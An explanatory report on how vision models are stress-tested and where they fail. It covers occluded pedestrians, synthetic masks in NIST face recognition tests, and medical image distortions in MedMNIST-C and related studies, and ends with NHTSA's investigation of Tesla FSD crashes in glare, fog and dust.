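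Objects in a street cover people in a few typical ways. Dollár, Wojek and colleagues studied about 54,000 views of partly hidden people for the Caltech pedestrian benchmark, filmed from a car in Los Angeles and described in *Pedestrian Detection*. The feet were hidden most often and the head least often, probably because most obstacles stand on the ground. The researchers divided each person into a grid of three columns and six rows, in which the visible part could form 126 different rectangles. Seven of these accounted for nearly 97% of the cases. A square at a random position, like VeriVis's sliding mask, is as likely to hide the head as the feet.

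Detectors do worse when the lower body is hidden. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians whose joints had been labelled as visible or hidden. For Cascade R-CNN, the best of the eight, the miss rate was 6.4 percentage points higher when the left ankle was hidden, but only 2.4 points higher when the left ear was. These figures aren't directly comparable, because an ear can be hidden when the person has turned their head, while a hidden ankle often means that a car is covering both legs.

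Training on artificially masked images may not prepare a detector for real occlusion. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) masked parts of people in the training images. This raised the detector's mAP by 4.1 points on the hard cases in KITTI, a set of German road scenes, but did not improve it on CityPersons, another set of street scenes.

### Measuring how much is hidden

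In the Caltech benchmark, labellers draw one box around the person's whole body, guessing where the hidden parts are, and a second box around the visible part. Then

hidden fraction = 1 − (area of the visible box / area of the full box).

Suppose the full box around a pedestrian is 41 pixels wide and 100 tall, and a parked car covers the lowest 40 pixels. The visible box is 41 by 60 pixels, so 40% of the full box is hidden. Dollár and colleagues call this heavy occlusion, which covers the range 35–80%, and they call 1–35% partial occlusion. Above 80%, the person is usually hidden completely.

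Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017), in *CityPersons*, added similar boxes to the 5,000 Cityscapes images. Labellers draw a line from the top of the head to the feet, and software turns it into a full box whose width is 0.41 times its height. The visible box is the tightest one around the person's visible pixels. (The paper calls the visible area divided by the full area the "occlusion ratio", although this is the visible share.)

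Rectangles measure occlusion only roughly. If an obstacle covers someone diagonally, a rectangle may not represent the visible part, and Caltech then records 0% occlusion. CityPersons can overstate occlusion. Someone standing sideways with their legs together might be 25 pixels wide and 100 tall, but the full box would still be 41 pixels wide, so the formula would count them as 39% hidden although nothing is in front of them.

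### What the "reasonable" subset leaves out

Most papers report results for the "reasonable" subset, which contains people at least 50 pixels tall and at most 35% hidden. The scoring software ignores everyone else, so finding or missing them doesn't affect a detector's score. The Caltech score always leaves out people cut off by the edge of the image, and the CityPersons pedestrian score leaves out cyclists and people who are sitting.

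The 50-pixel limit excludes people more than about 36 metres from Caltech's camera, a distance a car at 55 km/h covers in 2.4 seconds. The limit on occlusion excludes many people at closer range. About 70% of the pedestrians in the Caltech videos are at least partly hidden in at least one frame, and 19% are at least partly hidden in every frame in which they appear.

Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, show an example where the subset leaves out a person standing directly in front of the car. They therefore re-sorted the people in CityPersons using pixel-level labels. The foreground consists of clearly visible people at least 190 pixels tall. A person of that height is about 22 metres away, the distance they calculate for emergency braking from 30 km/h. Only 348 people are in the foreground and 1,269 are in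 the background, so distant people dominate the usual score.

The new grouping changed the ranking of the four detector designs tested. FPN-ResNet-50 came last on the reasonable subset, with an average miss rate of 11.6%, but second in the foreground, with 4.5%. The foreground results were close, so their order may be partly due to chance.

The foreground group also leaves out anyone who is not clearly visible, even a child five metres away who is half hidden by a parked car. That child would belong to the group of people hidden by objects, which has 364 members. Another 438 people are hidden by other people.

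### How the miss rate is computed

A detector gives each box a confidence score, and the tester chooses how high the score must be for the box to count. Lowering this threshold results in fewer missed people but more false alarms.

A person counts as found if a predicted box and the full-body box have an IoU above 0.5. The detector must therefore estimate where the hidden parts of the body are. If someone is 55% hidden and the detector draws a perfect box around the visible part, the IoU is 0.45, so the person counts as missed and the box as a false alarm.

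The benchmark's score, the log-average miss rate, is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine thresholds, chosen to give between 0.01 and 1 false alarms per image. With three thresholds and miss rates of 40%, 20% and 10%, for example, the geometric mean would be the cube root of 40 × 20 × 10, or 20%, compared with an ordinary average of 23.3%. Because the score combines several thresholds, it doesn't show what share of pedestrians a car would miss at the one threshold its maker chooses.

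### Visible and heavily hidden people

*Imagine the Unseen* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) compares many detectors with the team's own, FeatComp++, which fills in features for the hidden parts of a body from those of visible people. "Heavy" means 35–80% hidden, so both columns exclude people who are almost completely hidden.

| Benchmark | Detector | Reasonable | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons | RepLoss | 11.6% | 54.8% |
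| CityPersons | CSP | 11.0% | 40.6% |
| CityPersons | F2DNet | 8.7% | 32.6% |
| CityPersons | FeatComp++ | 7.6% | 31.8% |
| Caltech | F2DNet | 2.2% | 38.7% |
| Caltech | FeatComp++ | 2.8% | 24.6% |

RepLoss and CSP are almost equal on the reasonable subset but 14 points apart on heavily hidden people. The result also depends on how "heavy" is defined. CSP's miss rate is 49.3% in the comparison by Feifel and colleagues, where the heavy group also includes people more than 80% hidden.

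The overall miss rate depends on how many people are heavily hidden. If *s* is their share and the detector misses 7.6% of the others and 31.8% of them, the overall rate is

(1 − *s*) × 7.6% + *s* × 31.8%.

| Share heavily hidden | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% |
| 21% (as in Caltech's test images) | 12.7% |
| 32% (as in CityPersons' validation images) | 15.3% |
| 60% | 22.1% |

Every row uses the same detector, but its miss rate more than doubles between a fairly open street and a crowded one. FeatComp++'s published score for the two CityPersons groups together is 19.5%, higher than the 15.3% in the table, partly because geometric means don't combine like ordinary averages. Another reason may be that extra boxes around heavily hidden people count as false alarms once those people are no longer ignored, which forces the tester to use a stricter threshold.

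On Caltech, F2DNet beats FeatComp++ on the reasonable subset. By the same formula, however, it would have the lower overall miss rate only if fewer than about 4% of people were heavily hidden. The share in Caltech's test images is 21%, so FeatComp++ would have the lower overall miss rate there.

Recent detectors still do much worse on hidden people. Onyenweaku and colleagues found that YOLOv8x, a widely used detector, missed 3% of visible pedestrians and 27% of largely hidden ones on KITTI. These are ordinary miss rates on a different dataset, so they can't be compared directly with the scores above. *DensePed-Lite* (2026), which describes a detector for crowds, reports its gains as recall (the share of people found) rather than log-average miss rate.

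### Noticing that someone is partly hidden

A car could slow down if its software knew it was seeing only part of a person. Onyenweaku and colleagues detect this by comparing two estimates of each pedestrian's distance. The first uses the height of the detector's box, since people look smaller from farther away. The second uses a network that estimates the distance to every visible surface, and takes the nearest surface inside the box. If another car covers the person's legs, the nearest surface is that car, so the second estimate is too short. In one image, the two estimates were 20.8 and 13.6 metres.

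Given one heavily hidden and one fully visible pedestrian, this comparison identified the hidden one about 91% of the time. It did almost as well among people at similar distances, so distance alone doesn't explain the result. But it needs a box from the detector, so it can't help with the 27% of largely hidden people whom the detector missed.

### NIST's drawn masks

At a passport gate, face recognition software compares a new photograph with a stored one and decides whether they show the same person. Rejecting the right person is called a false non-match, and accepting an impostor is called a false match.

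When people began wearing masks in 2020, NIST needed results quickly, so it drew the masks with software. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, tested 89 pre-pandemic algorithms on 6.2 million photographs of a million people. The stored photographs came from immigration benefit applications and showed uncovered faces. The new photographs came from webcams at US border crossings, and the software added masks of varying shape, colour and height to the faces in them.

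With a threshold that let through at most one impostor in 100,000, the best algorithms wrongly rejected about 0.3% of people without masks and about 5% of those wearing the largest mask, which hid around 70% of the face. Among 10,000 travellers, the mask would raise the number wrongly rejected from about 30 to about 500. Some algorithms that rejected fewer than 1% of uncovered faces rejected 20% to 50% of masked ones, so good results without masks did not reliably predict good results with them.

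That November, Ngan and colleagues published a second round of tests, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (2020), covering 65 algorithms that developers had submitted since mid-March. The first three rows of the table give the median algorithm's false non-match rate with a mask as a multiple of its rate without one.

| | Earlier algorithms | Later algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Mask below the nose | 10 times | 6 times |
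| Mask over part of the nose | 25 times | 20 times |
| Mask up to near the eyes | 36 times | 30 times |
| Wide mask compared with a rounder one | about 2 times | about 1.5 times |
| Colours with more errors | black, compared with light blue | black and red, compared with light blue and white |

The increase for the same earlier algorithms was tenfold or 36-fold, depending on how high NIST drew the mask. NIST found no explanation for the effect of the mask's colour.

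*Unravelling the Effect of Image Distortions for Biased Prediction* (Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues, 2021) helps explain why the nose matters. The researchers covered one region of the face at a time and tested four recognition models, including ArcFace. The next table shows ArcFace's accuracy.

| Covered region | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Mouth | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| Nose | 92.4% | 75.0% |
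| Whole mask area | 92.0% | 69.0% |

Covering the nose raised errors nearly as much as covering the whole mask area. Covering the mouth had a smaller effect, but it still raised the error for women from 0.33% to 1.90%, nearly six times as high. This fits NIST's finding that even a mask worn below the nose multiplied errors. A single average would hide the large gap between men and women, and NIST's two rounds did not report masked results by demographic group.

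### Later algorithms and real masks

The later algorithms had a median false non-match rate on masked faces about 25% lower than the earlier ones, and some developers cut their rates by as much as a factor of ten. Even in the best cases, masks raised the false non-match rate from 0.3–0.5% to 2.4–5%.

The second round also tested pairs in which both photographs showed masked faces, as might happen if an airport photographed passengers at check-in and again at the gate. Most algorithms accepted 10 to 100 times as many impostors on these pairs at the same threshold, whereas a mask in only one photograph had usually reduced false matches slightly. A tester who used masks in only one photograph of each pair would therefore have concluded that masks inconvenience people but pose no security risk.

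Neither round used photographs of people wearing real masks, so NIST's results can't show whether real masks produce the same error rates. Ngan and colleagues give several reasons why the rates might differ. Real masks fit people differently and may carry patterns or logos. A camera may also react to a real mask, which it can't do if software draws the mask afterwards. For instance, a dark mask may cause the camera to brighten the picture and overexpose the area around the eyes, which the algorithm relies on most. They advise anyone who runs such a system to test it using their own cameras and people wearing real masks.

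### Scoring the drive instead of the picture

Pedestrian benchmarks score each image separately, but a car's safety also depends on when the mistakes occur. Suppose two detectors each process 100 frames over ten seconds and miss a pedestrian in ten of them, so both have a miss rate of 10%. The first detector's misses are scattered, so it finds the pedestrian again a tenth of a second after each one. The second misses the pedestrian in the first ten frames after they step out. At 30 km/h, the car travels 8.3 metres in that second before it can react.

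A closed-loop test measures such consequences because the system's own actions determine what it sees next. If blur makes a simulated car drift left, the next image shows the road from farther left, and the car may recover or drift further. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) ran such tests in the driving simulator CARLA and in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. They disturbed the sensors with noise, occlusion, glare, jitter, colour fringes and delay while the agent carried out tasks such as responding to a stop sign or turning right. They scored the agent by its reward for doing the task well, and in Safety Gymnasium they also recorded a separate penalty for unsafe events such as collisions.

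Zollicoffer and colleagues use an agent with a world model, a network that predicts what the sensors will show next. They measure how far each observation differs from this prediction and let the agent ignore the sensors that cause large differences. In Safety Gymnasium, this agent was the most robust of those they compared. In CARLA, it kept earning high rewards as more sensors failed, and under noise it did about as well as an agent trained on that kind of noise.

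In the tests with several sensors, at least one sensor always remained undisturbed, so the results don't show what would happen if fog affected every camera. Because the method discards unexpected images, an agent using it could also discard an image of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and the test would reveal this only if it included such pedestrians.

How a test combines its measurements matters as much for reward and cost as it does for miss rates. Zollicoffer and colleagues report the ratio of reward to cost alongside the reward. An agent with a reward of 100 and a cost of 10 has the same ratio as one with a reward of 20 and a cost of 2, although the first causes five times as much harm. A good driving score can also hide poor recognition, since a car that never detects pedestrians will do well on an empty road.

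A recognition test can't score a model on a pedestrian who is completely hidden behind a van, but a careful driver would still slow down. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests driving models on this situation. It checks their planned paths at set moments before and after a pedestrian emerges. Two of the models are allowed to brake unnecessarily in at most 10% of cases before the pedestrian emerges. The test is open-loop, so the car doesn't carry out the plan and the next image doesn't depend on it. The test can show that a model planned to brake too late, but not whether the car would have hit the pedestrian.

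## Distortions specific to medical images: MedMNIST-C

ImageNet-C's fifteen distortions include snow, frost and fog, which do not occur in CT scans. ImageNet-C also omits common faults in medical images, such as air bubbles on tissue slides. *MedMNIST-C*, which Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig published in 2024, keeps the design of ImageNet-C but gives each kind of medical image its own list of distortions.

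### A separate list for each kind of image

The benchmark uses twelve existing sets of labelled images, with each image 224 by 224 pixels. The sets include no MRI or endoscopy, but they cover nine other kinds of imaging: tissue slides, blood cell microscopy, high-speed microscopy, chest X-rays, abdominal CT, skin photographs taken through a magnifier, retinal photographs, retinal cross-sections made with light, and breast ultrasound.

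Di Salvo and colleagues chose the distortions from published work on the faults that occur when hospitals take and process each kind of image. The lists for skin photographs and tissue slides differ most in noise and in the last row:

| Category | Skin photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | JPEG compression, pixelation | JPEG compression, pixelation |
| Noise | Gaussian, speckle, impulse, shot | none |
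| Blur | defocus, motion, zoom | defocus, motion |
| Colour | brightness up and down, contrast up and down | the same four, plus saturation |
| Specific to the task | black corners, printed characters | stain deposits, air bubbles |

The black corners come from the magnifier, and the characters are text that the camera puts over the picture.

The skin list omits surgeons' skin markings, and the slide list omits folded tissue and pen ink. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin cancer classifier, approved in Europe, that learned to associate surgeons' markings with melanoma. Its false positive rate rose by 40% in an outside test.

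MedMNIST-C applies each distortion at five severity levels, with separate settings for each set of images. The images' small size limits what the benchmark can test. If a chest X-ray shows an area 40 centimetres wide, each of its 224 columns of pixels covers about 1.8 millimetres, so much of the finest detail is lost before any distortion is applied.

### Bubbles, stains and speckle

To make a slide, a technician cuts a thin slice of tissue, lays it on glass, dyes it and puts a glass cover on top. An air bubble trapped under the cover bends light differently from the material around it, so it has a dark rim and makes the cells beneath look distorted. A stain deposit is a clump of dye that has settled on the slide instead of colouring the tissue evenly.

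Software usually cuts the scanned slide into small tiles. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out that a blurred tile goes into the diagnostic model the same way as a sharp one, and that the model has no mechanism for flagging the problem. Tools such as *HistoART* (2025) find the damaged tiles so that a laboratory can remove them before the model runs. Removing them prevents mistakes on those tiles but also discards any tumour cells they contain.

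Speckle in ultrasound has a different cause. The probe sends sound into the body and the machine builds a picture from the echoes. Many structures in the tissue are too small for the machine to separate, so their echoes overlap. Some echoes reinforce each other and produce a bright grain, while others cancel out and leave a dark one. Software commonly imitates this with

*x*′ = *x* + *c* × *x* × *z*,

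where *z* is a random number, as in Gaussian noise. The change grows with brightness. If *c* is 0.3 and *z* is 1, a pixel of 0.2 rises by 0.06 and a pixel of 0.6 by 0.18. This formula usually draws a new random number for every pixel, whereas real grains can span several pixels. The "clean" ultrasound images also contain real speckle already, so the test adds a second layer to the first.

### What the networks lost

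In medical collections, one class is often much more common than the others. On a set of 90 harmless moles and 10 melanomas, a classifier that labels every mole harmless would be 90% accurate. *MedMNIST-C* therefore uses balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, which would be 50% in this example. The last column of the table divides each network's balanced error by AlexNet's, as ImageNet-C does with ordinary error.

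| Network | Clean images | Distorted images | Error relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 131.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 114.8 |
| VGG-16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 93.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9% | 72.0% | 76.3 |

VGG-16 is the best network on clean images, but ViT-B/16, a transformer, beats it by 6 points on distorted ones. ResNet-50 does worse than AlexNet, although it did much better on ImageNet-C. The choice of distortions can't fully explain this, because ResNet-50 also trails AlexNet on clean images. Di Salvo and colleagues suggest that the size of the training sets matters, the smallest of which has 546 images.

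These scores don't show whether medical faults do more harm than ordinary blur and noise. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *MedFM-Robust*, using 12 general distortions and 28 medical ones. They report that nine of the fifteen distortions that most damaged segmentation were medical, but that count depends on how many medical distortions were tested. The average losses were closer. After full retraining for each task, the segmentation model MedSAM lost 2.1 points of IoU under general distortions and 2.6 under medical ones, and a second model lost about 2 points under each. A test that uses only general distortions could therefore estimate the average loss fairly well and still miss the particular fault that a clinic's equipment produces.

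### Training on matching distortions

Di Salvo and colleagues also used their distortions to augment the training data for ResNet-18. They measured performance by AUC, which for two classes is the chance that a diseased image gets a higher score than a healthy one. They trained one version without the category of distortion being tested and another with it. RandAugment is a general augmentation method that applies random changes to properties such as brightness, contrast and sharpness.

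| Training | All twelve sets | Skin photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation (AUC) | 84.1 | 78.1 | 92.5 |
| RandAugment | +3.9 | +4.1 | +4.3 |
| Medical distortions, tested category left out | +4.0 | +6.8 | +3.2 |
| Medical distortions, all categories | +9.2 | +16.3 | +7.2 |

More than half of the 9.2-point gain disappears when the tested category is missing from training. The remaining gain is about the same as RandAugment's, although RandAugment had an advantage because its brightness and contrast changes resemble some of the test distortions. The 9.2-point gain also applies only to simulated faults.

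### Reflections from wet tissue

An endoscope carries its own lamp. Where the wet lining of the bowel faces the camera, it reflects the light straight back and leaves a white spot with no surface detail. Endoscopists call this form of glare specular reflection. In 26 real colonoscopy videos analysed for *C3VDv2*, a set of videos filmed in artificial colons, reflections covered 2.0% of the average frame in about 91 separate spots. In the artificial colons they covered 2.2%, but in about 208 smaller spots, so a simulation can match the total amount of glare without matching its pattern.

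Kayser, Soberanis-Mukul and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the effects of artifacts on automated polyp detection*, studied naturally occurring reflections. They ran a detector for polyps, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, on 55,411 unprocessed frames from a Munich hospital, and used a second network to mark the image faults. The table compares frames with each fault to frames without it. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of polyps it finds.

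| Fault | Frames affected | Precision (points) | Recall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections over more than 5% of the frame | 49% | −6.9 | +4.7 |
| Bubbles over more than 2% | 10% | −5.7 | +2.3 |
| Blur over more than half | 21% | +4.3 | −10.1 |

False alarms were more common with reflections and bubbles, and missed polyps were more common with blur. Kayser and colleagues think bubbles cause false alarms because they look like polyps.

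From the published counts, the detector missed about 22% of polyps that had a reflection inside their bounding box and 41% of those that had none. Kayser and colleagues suggest that such reflections make polyps easier to detect. Size could also explain the difference, since a large polyp close to the camera is both easier to find and more likely to contain a bright spot. There is no copy of each frame without reflections to test which explanation is right.

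In *White Light Specular Reflection Data Augmentation for Deep Learning Polyp Detection*, Nuñez, Vazquez and colleagues (2025) cut 300 real reflections out of colonoscopy images, varied their size and angle, and pasted one each into a fifth of the training images, away from any polyp. They hoped that the detector would stop confusing reflections with polyps. Instead, it found more polyps but also raised more false alarms, as recall rose from 63.6% to 71.5% and precision fell from 87.6% to 83.1%. For every 1,000 polyps, the new detector would find 715 instead of 636 and raise about 145 false alarms instead of 90. The overall score, mAP, improved by 3.2 points.

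Such gains may also shrink in other hospitals. Shin, Seol and colleagues (2026), in *Data augmentation method for computer-aided diagnosis using specular reflection*, trained a classifier to tell precancerous polyps from harmless ones, adding reflections to some training images and painting them out of others. The best model's AUC rose from 0.872 to 0.946 on their own data. The gains were only 0.012 and 0.007 on single images from two outside collections, but 0.043 on whole video clips from one of them.

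### Mirrored organs

Mirroring a chest X-ray moves the heart to the other side of the chest. Whether this changes the correct answer depends on the question. An enlarged heart is still enlarged, so *CELM*, a system for detecting enlarged hearts, trains on X-rays flipped at random half of the time. But mirroring changes which lung appears to contain a tumour, and it makes a normal patient appear to have situs inversus, a condition in which the organs of the chest and abdomen are mirrored. *MedMNIST-C* avoids the problem by leaving mirroring out.

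According to Rassekh's *Mirror Stress Test of TotalSegmentator and CADS* (2026), situs inversus affects about 1 person in 10,000. A hospital that scans 50,000 people a year would see about five. Rassekh mirrored CT scans, ran two widely trained organ-labelling models on them, then mirrored the outputs back and compared them with the outputs for the original scans. The comparison used the Dice score, which is twice the overlap of two regions divided by their combined size, so 1 is a perfect match.

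When a scan is mirrored, the correct labels depend on the organ. The right kidney moves to the left and the left kidney to the right, so their names should swap, and both models swapped them. A test that required every label to stay the same would have counted this as a failure. The spleen and liver are unpaired and should keep their names when they switch sides, but the spleen's Dice score was 0.00 for both models, and the liver's was between 0.33 and 0.40. In one scan, both models labelled the liver as spleen and the spleen as liver.

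Developers of such models often leave mirrored images out of training because mirroring would confuse the left and right labels. The models can then learn to find an organ by its position rather than its appearance. A developer could instead mirror the training scans and swap the left and right labels of paired organs. Rassekh did not test the models on real patients with situs inversus, so it is still unknown how often they fail on such patients.

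Models that answer questions can make a similar mistake. For *Your other Left!* (2025), Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues flipped and rotated CT slices and asked, for example, whether the liver was to the right of the stomach. GPT-4o's answers matched the image 50.6% of the time, no better than guessing, and matched normal anatomy 75.7% of the time. When the researchers marked the organs with letters and left their names out of the question, GPT-4o got more than 85% right, so it could identify the positions but relied on what it had learned about anatomy when the organs were named.

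### Blur that erases a lesion

Blur can erase microcalcifications from a mammogram. These tiny calcium deposits show up as white specks and can be an early sign of breast cancer. Oleszkiewicz, Makino and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the robustness of deep neural network classifiers for breast cancer screening*, found that removing fine detail lowered the AUC of one cancer classifier from 0.91 to 0.87 and of another from 0.83 to 0.77. They argue that some sensitivity to blur is desirable, because a classifier whose output never changed under blur could not be using the specks.

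A further difficulty is that the cancer labels in this collection come from biopsies, so they describe the patient rather than the image. If software blurs the mammogram of a patient with cancer, the label stays the same, but the blurred image may contain no sign of the cancer. The right response would then be to take another image.

Makino and colleagues investigated when blur removes information and when it only disrupts the network. Ten radiologists read 720 examinations, each blurred at random to one of nine levels, including no blur, and five networks classified the same examinations at every level. For microcalcifications, blur made both radiologists and networks worse at telling cancer from other cases. For soft tissue lesions, such as lumps, it had almost no effect on the radiologists' performance but still worsened the networks'.

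Training the networks on blurred images almost eliminated the harm for soft tissue lesions, so the main cause had been a lack of blurred images in training. For microcalcifications, some of the harm remained, especially under heavy blur, which suggests that the blur had removed the necessary information. With both groups of lesions combined, radiologists and networks appeared about equally robust. The study had only 30 cases of malignant soft tissue lesions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

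A tester could use the radiologists' results to set a separate blur limit for each finding. Blur that leaves a lump visible would be a fair test for lumps, but it might hide microcalcifications so completely that a model could only guess whether they were present.

### Naturally poor images

Most tests of medical foundation models still use simulated distortions. Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested five such models on *MedMNIST-C* and a similar benchmark of their own. All five performed much worse on the distorted images, though brief extra training on a few examples helped.

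The strongest support for simulation comes from *MedQ-Deg* (2026), which tested 40 models that take images and text. It reports that the models' ranking on simulated faults reliably predicted their ranking on real clinical images. As with bad weather on the road, a hospital can't work out from a correct ranking how many mistakes to expect.

When Cui and colleagues asked five models questions about synthetically distorted images, MedGemma, Google's medical model, had the smallest loss, 3.1 points. *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts* tested models on photographs of the retina with real faults, mild enough for the images to remain readable, and MedGemma had the largest losses. Its accuracy in detecting diabetic eye disease fell by 41%, and its specificity, the share of healthy eyes it recognises as healthy, fell by 77.5%.

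The two studies used different images and questions, so they don't prove that the synthetic test was wrong. Cui and colleagues averaged over several kinds of imaging, which could hide a weakness on retinal images. The retina study compared 100 good photographs with 100 different poor ones, so some of the loss may come from differences between the patients rather than faults in the images. But a clinic that chose MedGemma for eye screening because of its synthetic score could refer many healthy people to a specialist.

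For some kinds of imaging, there is little evidence about how image quality affects diagnostic software. In *Prostate MRI quality improvement*, a European working group warns that such software does worse on scans with real faults, and says the effect of image quality on it has not been studied enough.

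## Glare, fog and dust in the Tesla investigation

A car that drives into fog has only seconds to slow down or hand control to its driver. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla cars using Full Self-Driving (FSD) warn their drivers in time. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes under the driver's supervision. It relies only on cameras to detect what is on the road ahead.

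### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened the investigation on October 17, 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes under an order covering all carmakers. According to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), each car had FSD engaged when it entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. That crash happened in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023, according to Krisher's *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024).

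On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. This is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*, 2026).

| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| People killed | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicles (estimated) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Suspected problem | the system does not react appropriately to reduced visibility | the system does not detect that its view is degraded and warn the driver appropriately |

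NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first phase, gives the findings so far. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed other crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

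Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. This is a weaker claim than saying the update would have prevented those three, and the update probably would not have changed the other six. In the document that opened the second phase, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA extends its concern to the updated system. At that point the agency did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

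The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. The agency is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

### Failing to see and failing to detect it

The last row of the table shows a change in what NHTSA is investigating. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the alleged defect was a failure to fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility. The 2026 wording concerns only degradation detection and the warning. If FSD misses a stopped lorry in fog after telling the driver to take over, its degradation detection has worked even though its vision has failed.

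Most benchmarks in earlier sections measure only the first kind of failure. The second kind can matter more in a car with a supervising driver, because a driver who believes the system is working has less reason to intervene.

The two failures may also occur together. Suppose FSD misses a hazard in 1 of every 100 encounters in fog, and its degradation detection misses 1 in 10 degraded views. If these failures were independent, both would occur in 1 encounter in 1,000. But hazard detection and degradation detection depend on the same cameras, and an image that causes one to fail may also cause the other to fail. If degradation detection failed in half of the cases where FSD missed the hazard, both would fail in 1 encounter in 200. A carmaker therefore can't work out the combined risk from separate tests.

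### From radar and cameras to cameras alone

Tesla's cars used to combine cameras with a forward-facing radar, which sends out radio waves and times their echoes. Car radars typically use waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, so fog hardly weakens them. Sun glare doesn't affect radar either. But radar picks up only coarse detail, so the echo from a bridge or a road sign can be hard to tell from that of a stopped car.

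In mid-2021 Tesla began moving to cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. NHTSA notes that Tesla developed its degradation detection system as part of this change and sent it to existing and new cars as a software update.

Electrek, which openly criticizes the decision, has published messages in which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, defends it. Musk accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed at the time. He thought ordinary radar made the combined signal worse. Electrek's writer replied that high-resolution radars were already available, and reported that Tesla engineers had warned Musk about rain or sun blinding the cameras.

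Musk's argument has some merit in clear weather. If radar often mistakes a bridge for a stopped car, the software must either brake for bridges or learn to ignore such echoes, and in the second case the radar adds little. The argument is weaker in fog, where the cameras supply less information. Radar might have helped in the crashes where FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead, since vehicles reflect radio waves strongly, but NHTSA does not claim that it would have prevented them.

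Tesla has given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". In its July 2 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA calls the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and asks for the test records and internal messages behind it. The document is not public, but Electrek infers from its title and NHTSA's interest that it almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar detects what cameras miss.

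### What glare does to an image

Glare damages an image in two ways. One is saturation, which happens in the sensor. Each pixel collects electrons freed by incoming light, but it can hold only a limited number, and once it is full, more light changes nothing. Suppose the limit is 10,000 electrons, which the camera records as 255. If a patch of sunlit road would free 12,000 electrons and a white lorry would free 30,000, the camera would record both as 255, and no later processing could distinguish them.

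The other kind of damage comes from scattered light. Dust and smears on the glass, and reflections between lens surfaces, spread a small share of the sun's light across the picture. The sun is so much brighter than the road that even this small share can cover the whole picture in a pale haze, usually thickest near the sun.

In a hypothetical example, light from a pedestrian releases 400 electrons per pixel in the camera sensor, light from the wall behind releases 1,000, and scattered light adds 5,000 to both. Cameras usually store brightness on a compressed scale that assigns more of its values to dark tones. Here the stored value is 255 × (electrons / 10,000)^(1/2.2).

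| | Pedestrian | Wall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrons without glare | 400 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Electrons with the veil | 5,400 | 6,000 | 600 |
| Stored value without glare | 59 | 90 | 31 |
| Stored value with the veil | 193 | 202 | 9 |
| Stored value without glare, plus 112 | 171 | 202 | 31 |

The last row is the brightness distortion from VeriVis, which adds the same number to every pixel. It makes the wall as bright as real glare does, but the pedestrian still stands out by 31 grey values, compared with 9 under real glare. A network could pass this test easily and still miss the same pedestrian against a low sun.

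Adding a constant also leaves out noise. Light arrives at random, and a count typically varies by about its square root. Without glare, the difference of 600 electrons is 16 times the combined random variation of the two pixels. With the veil, it is only 5.6 times that variation, because the scattered light adds variation of its own. The constant also saturates areas that were already bright anywhere in the picture, whereas glare spreads from its source. A closer imitation would add an uneven veil to the electron counts, simulate the noise, cap the result at the sensor's limit and then convert it to stored values.

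### What counts as reduced visibility

NHTSA defines reduced visibility conditions as circumstances, such as particles in the air or light sources, that the vehicle cannot clear and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. According to a footnote, a vehicle may be able to clear, for example, general rain with wipers, darkness with headlights, and light shining into the camera with exposure compensation.

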